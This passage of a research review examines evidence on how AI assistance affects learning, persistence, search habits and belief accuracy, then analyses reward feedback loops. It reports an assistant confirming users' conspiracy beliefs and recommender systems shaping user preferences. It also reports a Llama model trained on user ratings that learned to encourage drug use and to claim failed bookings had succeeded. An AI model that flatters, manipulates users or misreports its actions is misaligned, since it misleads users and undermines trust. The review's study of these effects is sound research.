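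The students' own impressions were also a poor guide to how much they had learned. Bastani and colleagues report that students often asked GPT Base for solutions and copied them, but did not think they had learned less as a result. Students with GPT Tutor more often asked for help or tried an answer themselves.

### Fewer errors, less effort

Experienced people become learners again when they take up an unfamiliar tool. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it, including a timer that keeps counting while other functions run. Half could use an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

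The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. Shen and Tamkin report a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The effect is large, at 0.74 standard deviations, but its true size is uncertain because the study had only 52 participants. The AI group was not significantly faster, though everyone in it finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

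The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had made more errors while coding and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to recognise errors. If so, the programmers who used AI missed the practice they would most need for checking its work.

People can also miss out on practice by giving up. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online trials with 1,222 American adults. Two used fraction problems, from 5/6 − 1/3 up to problems with three steps, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a college entrance test. The AI group worked with GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction trials, GPT-5 already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After about ten minutes the sidebar disappeared without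 warning, and everyone got the same three final problems to solve alone, with no penalty for skipping any.

| Trial | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who couldn't do basic fractions, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that check by using the AI. In the second trial, which tested everyone's skill beforehand, the gap in problems solved shrank from 0.45 to 0.20 standard deviations, and the gap in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the reading trial, both gaps were about 0.42 standard deviations. The AI group solved fewer problems in all three trials, but the evidence that its members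 gave up sooner is less consistent.

Ten minutes with a chatbot can't make an adult forget fractions. The control group had just had more practice, which may account for some of the difference. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to expect problems to take seconds, so working alone feels harder than before. Some participants may have been annoyed to lose the chatbot. Participants weren't paid for correct answers, so giving up didn't reduce their pay, and a reward for each correct answer might have closed much of the gap.

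These trials are better evidence about motivation than about skill. A small loss of persistence could still matter a lot to someone with years of learning ahead. Ferdman treats the will as the capacity that all the others depend on, and a pupil who gives up sooner on fractions will probably give up sooner on algebra too.

### Is it the AI or the missing thought?

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings from the same trial and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they used the assistant. The four people who had it write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four, who kept asking it to find and fix their errors, averaged 24% and were also the slowest. The seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, about the same as the programmers without AI. The two who let the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%.

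In Liu and colleagues' second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. These participants solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76% and the control group solved 77%.

Participants in Liu and colleagues' trial chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the results don't establish that hints are safe and answers are harmful. The 37 people who had the AI and reported never using it solved 89% of the final problems, well above the control group, although both had worked unaided. The groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start, so those problems must have missed some difference in skill or determination. That difference could also explain why people who asked for hints did better than people who asked for answers.

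In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the use of AI from the loss of independent thought. They gave 124 adults puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. Participants worked alone for eight minutes, practised for twenty, and then worked alone again. During practice, one group had no AI. The other two could give up either 0.1 or 0.18 of the point they would earn for solving the puzzle to have a simulated assistant reveal the position of one object.

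All three groups improved, with average gains of 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. This order is consistent with easy help slowing learning, but the difference between the no-AI and cheap-help groups passed only a lenient statistical test. At the end, the groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group was slower.

Wu and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate each person's underlying ability before and after practice. People who spent a larger share of practice time working on their own before asking for help tended to improve more, but the number of times they asked did not predict improvement. An extra minute alone, out of twenty, went with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the final phase. This fits the idea that people learn less when AI replaces their own reasoning, and that asking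 for help is harmless in itself. But the estimate only just excludes zero effect, and people who think for longer before asking may learn faster anyway. The assistant revealed positions without explaining them, so the experiment didn't test an AI system that teaches.

A review that Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford published in November 2026 found mixed results in trials of requiring independent thought, which should improve learning if such thought is what matters. In one trial, American students who had to attempt a task before they could use AI did not learn significantly more. In another, a system decided whether and when university students in Spain could use AI for reading. These students scored higher than those with unrestricted access, but not significantly differently from those with no access.

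In a third trial, of 199 American college students, those who got the correct answer and an explanation straight away did better on a later test than those whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints. This is hard to reconcile with the Turkish result if GPT Tutor worked only by withholding answers. But GPT Tutor also drew on guidance from teachers, which may have mattered as much. A student who struggles without finding out why an answer is wrong may not learn much.

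### Learning from what the AI produces

Some people learn from AI even when it does most of the work. In *Learning Not Cheating* (Lira et al., 2025), people practised writing cover letters with an AI writing tool or alone. Those who used the tool put in less effort during practice, but later wrote better letters without AI than those who had practised alone. People who had only read an AI-written letter did about as well as those who had practised with the tool.

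This challenges Richardson and colleagues' comparison of learning from finished work to learning to paint by looking at paintings. But a cover letter follows conventions, and a good one shows most of what its writer needs to know, whereas a working program contains no trace of the errors its author had to find. Examples may therefore teach well when the skill is visible in the finished work, and poorly when it lies in steps that can't be seen there. The insurance recruits could learn the layout of a good report from the assistant's drafts, but probably not how to notice that the claims data are incomplete.

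Workers can also learn from examples on the job. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer service agents who received suggested replies while chatting with customers. The agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the less experienced agents gained the most. When the system broke down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before it arrived. The breakdowns were not a planned experiment, and some of the improvement may have come from ordinary experience. But this improvement is hard to explain if the agents had only been copying suggestions. They could ignore a suggestion, and they saw at once how the customer responded.

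Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without technical training who used AI for data science. The AI worked like an "exoskeleton", and the consultants' new abilities disappeared when they no longer had it. They were no worse than before they used AI, so they had failed to learn new skills rather than lost old ones.

AI explanations can also help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised mathematics with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or none. Those with ChatGPT's help improved by 17%, and those with no help by 1.85%. The gains from ChatGPT's help and the tutors' help did not differ significantly. However, any teaching material could easily do better than no help at all.

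In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, which Walker and colleagues describe, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical subject and wrote an essay, using either AI or traditional resources. The students who used AI knew more about the subject afterwards, both immediately and a week later. Those who used it mainly to draft the essay wrote better essays, but their advantage disappeared when they later wrote one without AI.

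Most of this evidence fits the rule that AI helps people learn a skill when they still do the part of the task that requires it. A student can let AI explain a subject she wants to understand, but if she wants to learn to write, she has to do some of the writing. Experiments haven't established this rule, since people often choose which part to hand over, and Lira and colleagues' cover-letter results are an exception to it. Walker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion but add that neither kind of use consistently improves learning.

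### Two years with a tutor that pupils rarely consulted

Most of these trials lasted an hour or two, but *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two school years. Pupils who were behind in mathematics already attended daily remedial sessions. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy, a website with exercises and videos. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, asks guiding questions and doesn't supply answers. The other grades continued with their usual small-group teaching, worksheets and, in most schools, other mathematics software.

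The pupils assigned to Khan Academy gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year on the district's mathematics test. The effect was close to zero in the first year and larger in the second, when they practised more, though the difference between the years could be due to chance. The average effect of human tutoring programmes is about 0.3 standard deviations. The gain was about what earlier research would predict from the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

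The tutor may have added so little because pupils made little use of it. In the second year, 96% of the 563 pupils whose records could be matched wrote to Khanmigo at least once. But the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercises where they had made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the rest were bare numbers, clicks on a suggested prompt or replies such as "idk". In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but pupils wrote to it no more often.

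Two years of access to the trial's guided tutor did pupils no apparent harm. This offers only limited reassurance, because few of them depended on it, and dependence is what worries supporters of the erosion view. Pupils in both groups could also have used other chatbots for their homework. Together with the Turkish trial, the result suggests that pupils may rely most on the kind of AI that teaches them least. However, the Turkish students did use their guided tutor in special sessions at school, so pupils don't always avoid help that makes them think.

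### From minutes to years

Walker and colleagues found strong causal evidence in 52 of the 1,686 papers in a Stanford collection on AI in education. Of the 868 papers most recently added, 201 described randomised trials or close substitutes, but only 32 met the reviewers' standard. Even the good studies provide little evidence about lasting effects. The follow-up tests that showed persistent gains took place between three days and a week later. The trials that found harm mostly tested people even sooner. The Turkish students took their exam in the same session as their practice, and Liu and colleagues' participants began their final problems as soon as the AI was removed.

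*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study without random assignment, is the best sign so far that the harm isn't confined to short experiments. It analysed millions of records from a commercial mathematics platform, covering eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and compared text problems, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which were harder to enter. According to Walker and colleagues' summary, students came to spend less time practising the text problems than the graph problems, and they also did worse on text problems in supervised tests. A general decline in students' ability would have affected both kinds, so chatbots are the most plausible cause.

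Two other studies are less informative. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found differences in how cohorts of learners in an elite field practised. These differences were consistent with AI use, but the study could not show that AI caused them. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that the effects of AI did not vary significantly with study length. If harm built up steadily, one might expect a trend, but university courses are too short to show what happens over a career.

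Learners might make up for a small loss in each session, because a recruit who learns less from each report may write many more of them, and a programmer who misses an idea today may meet it again next week. Or the losses might compound, because later skills depend on earlier ones. A pupil who never masters fractions can't follow algebra, and handing more of the algebra to AI won't fix that. Short trials can't distinguish these possibilities, but they do establish that AI can reduce learning without the learner noticing, and that it doesn't always do so.

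Newer AI systems may make the losses larger. Shen and Tamkin think some of the programmers in their study may have learned something from the several minutes they spent working out what to ask. They expect people to learn even less when they use AI agents, which can carry out a task with much less guidance.

To find out whether learners catch up, researchers would need to follow new trainees for several years. They could randomly assign some to use AI freely, some to use it only after trying a task themselves, and some to work without it. Every six months, all the trainees would do familiar and unfamiliar tasks without AI and look for errors in an AI system's work. At the end, everyone would get the same few months of training without AI. If the trainees who had used AI freely soon caught up, it would only have delayed their learning, but if they stayed behind, that would be never-skilling.

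The group without AI would be the hardest to maintain. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next, despite stricter warnings. Screen recordings solved the problem for a session of an hour or so, but few trainees would accept them for years. A more realistic trial would let everyone use AI and randomly vary how many supervised hours a week they practised without it. This would show how much unaided practice a beginner needs, though not what happens to people who never use AI.

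## Do people change how they search, check and believe?

An experienced analyst who could spot missing claims data but no longer looks has changed an epistemic habit, unlike a recruit who lacks the skill to spot it. A test of unaided performance can miss this change because people tend to look harder when they know they are being tested than they do at work.

People discussing AI often confuse three claims about such changes: that people put less effort into a task while AI is helping them, that this becomes a habit that lasts even when they work without AI, and that their beliefs become less accurate. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. For example, if the analyst stops looking up routine figures and the assistant gets them right more often than she did, she checks less but her beliefs become more accurate.

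### What an answer offers that a list does not

Researchers can separately measure how widely people search, whether they check, how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and whose word they take. For each of these habits, an AI answer and a list of sources make different behavior easy.

With a list of links, a reader has to choose a page to learn anything, and seeing the alternatives invites comparison. An AI answer already looks complete, which makes it easy to stop there. Researchers can measure the difference by counting the pages people open.

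Checking also becomes a separate step when students use AI. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* points out that web search requires students to open and compare pages, while an AI answer lets them go straight to writing their own answer. Students can combine the two, asking AI to clarify a problem and then confirming the facts with a search engine, but a student who already has a finished answer needs a reason to check it.

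When readers see that sources disagree, they have a reason not to be too sure. A single fluent answer from an assistant may leave out the disagreement, although it can also include how uncertain a claim is, which a list of links can't. Researchers test whether people's confidence matches their accuracy by asking how sure they are and comparing this with how often they are right. Someone who is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers should get about eighty right.

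Finally, a list of search results shows a hospital, a newspaper and a stranger's blog as separate sources, while an AI answer may merge them into a single account. One way to measure whom people trust is to count how often they change their minds after advice. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 410 people guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice, and could then revise their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants' choices, which let the researchers control its accuracy. Users can also object to an assistant's answer and get a reply, which they can't do with a list.

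### Fewer pages opened

The best evidence on how widely people search comes from a randomised experiment that its researchers describe in ProMarket. In early 2026, more than 1,000 people installed a browser extension that either left Google's AI Overviews (summaries above the links) in place or removed them. Over two weeks, the appearance of an overview cut clicks on unpaid links by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without any click by 34.5%. People searched just as often with the overviews as without them.

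So a summary does make people look at fewer sources. Whether that matters depends on the question, since someone who wants to know the boiling point of ethanol gains little from opening three pages. The experiment also gives some reassurance that people used to summaries can still use a list of links. Google had been showing overviews since 2024, so many participants must have been used to them, yet those whose overviews were removed clicked on more links than those who kept them. They may still have clicked less than they would have if overviews had never existed.

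Search habits can also change slowly. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of people's web searches before and after they started using a large language model. They used the model every week but kept searching as before until around week 20, when their use of traditional search engines began to fall. It ended up 21.7% below its earlier average. A two-month experiment would have missed this decline. The researchers think people spent the first months learning which questions a chatbot handles well.

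This is evidence of a lasting change in habit, but only in where people take their questions. These users chose when to start using a chatbot, so something else in their lives may have changed at the same time. People who search less may be asking the chatbot several follow-up questions, and the number of Google searches doesn't measure whether they examine its answers.

### Giving advice after reading a summary

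Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven online and laboratory experiments, with 10,462 participants, on what people learn from a summary (abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, 2025). In the first experiment, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden, learned about the subject from either Google or ChatGPT, and then wrote the advice (Hedrih, *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, 2026).

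Across the experiments, people who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter, less original and more similar from person to person. infoDOCKET (2025) reports a separate experiment in which 1,501 people rated advice without knowing where it came from. They found the advice based on AI less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

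The Google users might have found better information, so Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same results, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. Another experiment compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview to keep the brand the same. The difference remained, even when the summaries came with live web links. Melumad and Yun conclude that people learn more deeply when they have to find and combine the material themselves.

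The participants had little reason to try hard, because they were paid the same whatever they wrote and the friend was imaginary, although later experiments used topics that mattered to participants personally. People who care about the result might read a summary and then look further. The measures are also indirect, because time spent, self-reports and the richness of a piece of advice don't show how much someone knows. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, the students who used AI learned more. The two results are compatible if AI helps people learn what they set out to learn, while searching also teaches them things they weren't looking for.

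Melumad and Yun's experiments therefore give strong evidence that people put in less effort and moderate evidence that they learn less deeply. Like the loss of persistence that Liu and colleagues found after ten minutes with a chatbot, these effects were measured in a single sitting and may not last. The experiments also don't show that anyone formed false beliefs about vegetables.

### What the brain recordings can show

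*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely reported study of effort. In three equal groups, 54 adults wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. Each group worked the same way for three sessions. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without a tool and those who had written without one used ChatGPT. The four sessions took place over four months.

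Participants wore scalp electrodes that recorded their brains' electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG) while they wrote. Connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals at different electrodes were related, was strongest and most widespread in people who wrote without tools, weaker in those who used a search engine and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. When they wrote without tools in the fourth session, their connectivity was reduced in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues took as a sign of "under-engagement".

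Such recordings can show that people's brains worked differently while they used ChatGPT, but not that anyone's ability had declined. Some difference is expected, since reading and editing a paragraph is a different task from composing one. In *Comment on*, a critique of the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) note that lower connectivity can also reflect a shift of attention, a change of strategy or weaker motivation. Kosmyna and colleagues counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer significant connections did not necessarily have less brain activity overall. By the same count, the ChatGPT group had more significant connections than the unaided group in one frequency band.

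The study also has statistical problems. Stanković and colleagues calculate that its design needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Kosmyna and colleagues also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without clearly explaining how they chose the pairs or corrected for chance findings.

The fourth session is the most relevant to lasting habits, but it is also the weakest part of the study. Only a third of the participants returned for it, and they wrote on topics they had already written about. Nobody wrote on a familiar topic with the same tool as before, so the effect of switching tools can't be separated from the effect of repetition. The paper also reports the session's quoting results in opposite directions in two places.

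The difficulty with quoting in the earlier sessions is more convincing, but it has a simple explanation: people remember sentences they wrote better than sentences they pasted. The search engine group used outside sources but quoted their essays as well as the unaided group did, as one would expect if memory depends on who composes the text. Like Melumad and Yun's experiments, the study supports the claim about effort, but "cognitive debt", Kosmyna and colleagues' term for a harm that builds up over time, remains a hypothesis.

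### What people say about their own habits

Surveys can cover ordinary life, which short experiments can't observe. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) set out to study lasting habits instead of single lapses. In spring 2025 they surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. The students rated how much they trusted and used generative AI in their coursework. They also rated their habits of reflection (noticing gaps in what they understand), critical thinking and wanting to know why something is true.

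Students who used AI more reported weaker thinking habits. A student whose AI use was one standard deviation above average scored 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need to understand. Students who trusted AI more also used it more. Those who were keen on technology, confident with it and willing to take risks were more prone to the pattern, and previous experience with AI did not protect them.

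Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a cycle in which using AI weakens these habits and weaker habits lead to more use. But they surveyed the students only once, so the results would look the same if unreflective students had been quicker to take up AI. A student who never enjoyed asking why a method works has an obvious reason to use a system that supplies the answer. The students also rated themselves, and people who seldom reflect on their own thinking may misreport how often they do it.

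A 2025 survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University has similar limits. In it, 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information, such as analysts and programmers) gave 936 examples of tasks they had done with generative AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. According to Choudhuri and colleagues, workers also moved from reasoning towards evaluating what the AI produced. This could be a sensible use of time. A worker who trusts an assistant to reword a routine email is probably right to, and has no reason to think hard about it. Not checking would be a bad habit only if it extended to tasks where the assistant often goes wrong.

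In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German university three times in about six months and gave them four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty. The share who used AI every day rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. In the last survey, 47.8% of answers to the hardest problem were correct, but about 82% of those who had used ChatGPT for it believed the solution was right.

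The gap is large, but it isn't reliable enough to be alarming. The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, some people left and others joined between them, and at least 13 of the 36 in the second survey did not take part in the third. Women made up a third of the second group and 61% of the last, so the rise in daily use may partly reflect who answered. Only people who used ChatGPT rated their confidence, while the accuracy figure covers everyone who submitted a solution, so the two percentages may describe different people. The study shows what to measure, but without a comparison group it can't establish whether AI made anyone's confidence less accurate, because people were overconfident about hard problems long before ChatGPT.

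### What happens in real conversations

Records of real conversations avoid the problem of self-report. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they used Claude models to classify the conversations and summarise groups of them. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace her value judgements with the AI's, or lead her to act against her own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a single conversation rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

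Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together were much more frequent on some subjects:

| Subject of conversation | Moderate or severe potential, any kind |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Society and culture | about 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
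| Software development | under 1% |

About 40% of all conversations were about software, which keeps the overall rate low. Sharma and colleagues consider 100 million conversations a day a conservative figure for a large chatbot. At that volume, the rate of severe reality distortion would mean about 76,000 such conversations a day.

The false belief usually started with the user, who brought a suspicion to the AI, asked for confirmation, got it and built on it. An assistant that responds to each new point can help someone defend a belief as easily as test it. In one group of conversations, users treated technical glitches and coincidences as evidence that relatives or intelligence agencies were coordinating against them, and the AI replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". These users rarely checked their ideas against anything else, and most of the conversations escalated.

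Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways that seemed to go against their own values, typically by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. They think the true rates are probably higher, because people seldom return to a chat to describe what happened next. But the rates could also be too high. If a classifier flags one conversation in 2,000 and wrongly flags one in 4,000, half of the cases it finds are false. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale this check isn't strict enough to rule out such errors.

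Users tended to like these exchanges. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, though users can't mark an interaction down for a mistake they haven't noticed. Ratings fell below average only for interactions with signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, and these signs often included regret. The ratings don't prove that users prefer to be misled, because they apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply. Users may have liked the warmth and not cared much about the confirmation.

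The share of rated interactions with disempowerment potential rose over the year, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed too. The study analyzed each conversation separately, so it can't show whether anyone developed a habit of deferring to the AI. Unlike the experiments on effort, it addresses the claim about worse beliefs, but it has no comparison group. Without AI, some of these users would still have believed they were under surveillance, and might have found agreement on an internet forum.

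### When AI corrects a false belief

The strongest evidence that AI can improve beliefs comes from a randomised trial reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Each then had a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory with some participants and discussed an unrelated subject with the others. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average in the first group, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

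The trial suggests that people who believe conspiracy theories had seldom met evidence that addressed their own reasons. Someone writing a web page about the moon landings has to guess which photograph bothers the reader, whereas an assistant can answer the reader's own question. Many psychologists had thought that people hold conspiracy theories to satisfy emotional needs, so evidence would hardly change their minds.

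The trial and the Claude conversations differ mainly in the AI's goal. Costello and colleagues instructed the model to change the believer's mind. A user at home who asks an assistant whether her neighbours are spying on her gives it no such instruction, and it may agree with her. The trial therefore shows that conversation with AI can make beliefs more accurate, but not that everyday use does.

The participants ended up with more accurate beliefs, partly by taking an AI system's word for many facts in a few minutes. Their habits also improved if they learned to ask what evidence supports a theory. But if they learned only that the AI is usually right, they would be more likely to be misled by the next system that is wrong or that somebody has instructed to deceive them.

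### A longer test of habits

For *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) had people pursue their own informal learning with either ChatGPT or Google Search for eight days and keep a daily diary. A similar study could run for a year, with an extension like the one in the Google experiment to keep each group to its assigned kind of search. The change in search traffic took about 20 weeks to appear, so a much shorter trial could miss it.

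Every three months, everyone would research unfamiliar questions with both tools available. The researchers would plant errors in some of the AI answers and web pages, and could then record how many sources people opened, which errors they caught, how sure they were and how often they were right. If the group used to AI caught fewer errors even in web pages, a habit of not checking would have spread from AI to other sources. The researchers should also vary how reliable the AI is from one subject to another, to distinguish people who have adapted well by checking only where it often fails from people who check less everywhere.

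The AI group might check less and still be right more often. The erosion and adaptation views would then disagree about how much checking is worth for its own sake, and about how badly these people would fare if the AI became less reliable. Such a trial also needs questions with known answers, so it couldn't cover decisions like whether to leave a partner or forgive a brother. Yet relationships are the topic on which Sharma and colleagues found the most conversations that could lead a user astray.

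## Do changed users change what AI systems are trained to want?

Sharma and colleagues found that conversations that could mislead users got a higher share of thumbs up than average. If a developer trains on such ratings, its next model may mislead people more often. But the feedback view is right only if using AI has also changed what people approve of.

In this section, what a system is "trained to want" means the behaviour its training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a system produces responses, a scoring method gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The phrase does not imply that the system has desires or inner experience.

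### A student who comes to like ready answers

Suppose a student enjoys a challenge. On a scale from 0 to 1, she rates guided help, meaning hints and questions, at 0.6 and ready answers at 0.3. A single period of ready answers, perhaps a month, changes her taste, and from then on she rates them at 0.9. Over ten periods, the totals are:

| | Her ratings at the time | Her original standard |
|---|---|---|
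| Guided help throughout | 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 | 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 |
| Ready answers throughout | 0.3 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.4 | 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 |

If the developer trains the assistant to maximise its total rating, training will favour ready answers, even though they are worth half as much as guided help by the student's original standard. The assistant's behaviour changes her taste, and she then gives higher ratings.

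*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general account of such cases. Standard training methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores every outcome. Carroll and colleagues instead let the rule depend on the person's "cognitive state" (her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her judgement), which the system's actions can change. In the student's case, θ₀ is her state at the start and θₜ is her state in period t. Scoring each period of ready answers by θₜ gives a total of 8.4, which Carroll and colleagues call the real-time reward. Scoring every period by θ₀ gives 3.0, the initial reward. They argue that recommenders trained to maximise clicks over a long time in effect optimise for the real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

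They also proved that the problem occurs with other numbers. In their simplest case, a person has two possible states and can't go back after changing. If the system can earn a higher average rating from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, then over a long enough period, every strategy that maximises real-time reward will change her. The student meets this condition because 0.9 is more than 0.6.

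Training the assistant to look less far ahead would work for the student, since the two courses tie at 1.2 after two periods and ready answers pull ahead only in the third. But a recommender trained to look just one step ahead is rewarded for showing clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. Only training over a longer time span takes that loss into account. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of time span removes every incentive to influence people.

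### Which student should judge?

Using the student's original preferences as the standard avoids relying on ones the assistant produced, but it can hold her to views she would otherwise outgrow. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a man who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if he was bound to question them later. Likewise, if the student had at first wanted only ready answers, an assistant trained on that preference would never help her find out that she enjoys a challenge.

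Her new preferences matter too, since she really holds them and overruling them would be paternalistic. By her new standard, ten periods of ready answers are worth 9.0. But if we always judge by the changed person's preferences, any influence is justified as long as it leaves people pleased with the result.

We can't determine which standard is right from the numbers. Suppose the student is choosing music, and a month of listening raises her rating of an unfamiliar style from 0.3 to 0.9. The arithmetic is the same, but most people would call this an education.

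One compromise is to count both the old and new values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's view that a person choosing rationally weighs the values of their past, present and future selves. It also cites L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences transform people in ways they can't judge beforehand, which is a reason not to freeze anyone's current values. Suppose the student still rates guided help at 0.6 after her taste changes. Guided help is then worth 6.0 by either standard, while ready answers are worth 3.0 by the old one and 9.0 by the new. If both standards count equally, the two courses tie. Any other weighting favors one of them, but the theory includes no rule for choosing the weights.

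Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for an AI system and found a flaw in each. The most cautious objective permits only actions that no version of the person would consider worse than the system doing nothing. In one of their examples, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist who is then glad of the change. The cautious rule requires the system to leave him alone. This protects Bob, but the same rule could stop a teacher from assigning a difficult book. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

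### Experiments with simulated users

An earlier simulation, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), showed that training can lead a recommender to act on such an incentive. Carroll and colleagues trained some recommenders to maximise engagement over a whole series of choices and others to maximise it one step at a time. The long-term system scored 7.49 by users' preferences at each moment, but −0.08 by their initial preferences. The short-term system scored 5.71 and 1.99 respectively. Carroll and colleagues then changed the long-term system's training to give credit for content that would also have suited users' initial preferences and the ones they would have developed with random recommendations. That system scored 5.28 by users' preferences at each moment and 6.21 by their initial ones.

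The design of Carroll and colleagues' simulation favoured the theory. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which gave the system an incentive to steer people towards those tastes. The simulation therefore shows what training can do when such an incentive exists, but not how common such incentives are in real products.

Users might also try to steer the system. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people whose reflective side decides whether to engage with something and whose impulsive side decides for how long. The algorithm is designed to maximise engagement time, so a user who prefers something less tempting has to refuse some of what it offers, giving up some enjoyment now to get better suggestions later. Only users who look far enough ahead find this worthwhile, and the rest end up serving the algorithm's goal. Signalling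 a preference through a small extra effort, such as a click that brings no other benefit, greatly reduces the foresight users need. In this model users' interests stay fixed throughout a session, so the algorithm can learn the wrong preferences even from people it hasn't changed.

Language models can learn to exploit ratings in cruder ways. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its makers had already trained to behave safely. Over several rounds, they trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users talked about temptations such as drug use and rated the model highly if it encouraged them. In another, the model tried and failed to book a ticket. Users could not see the failure and disliked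 being told about it. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded.

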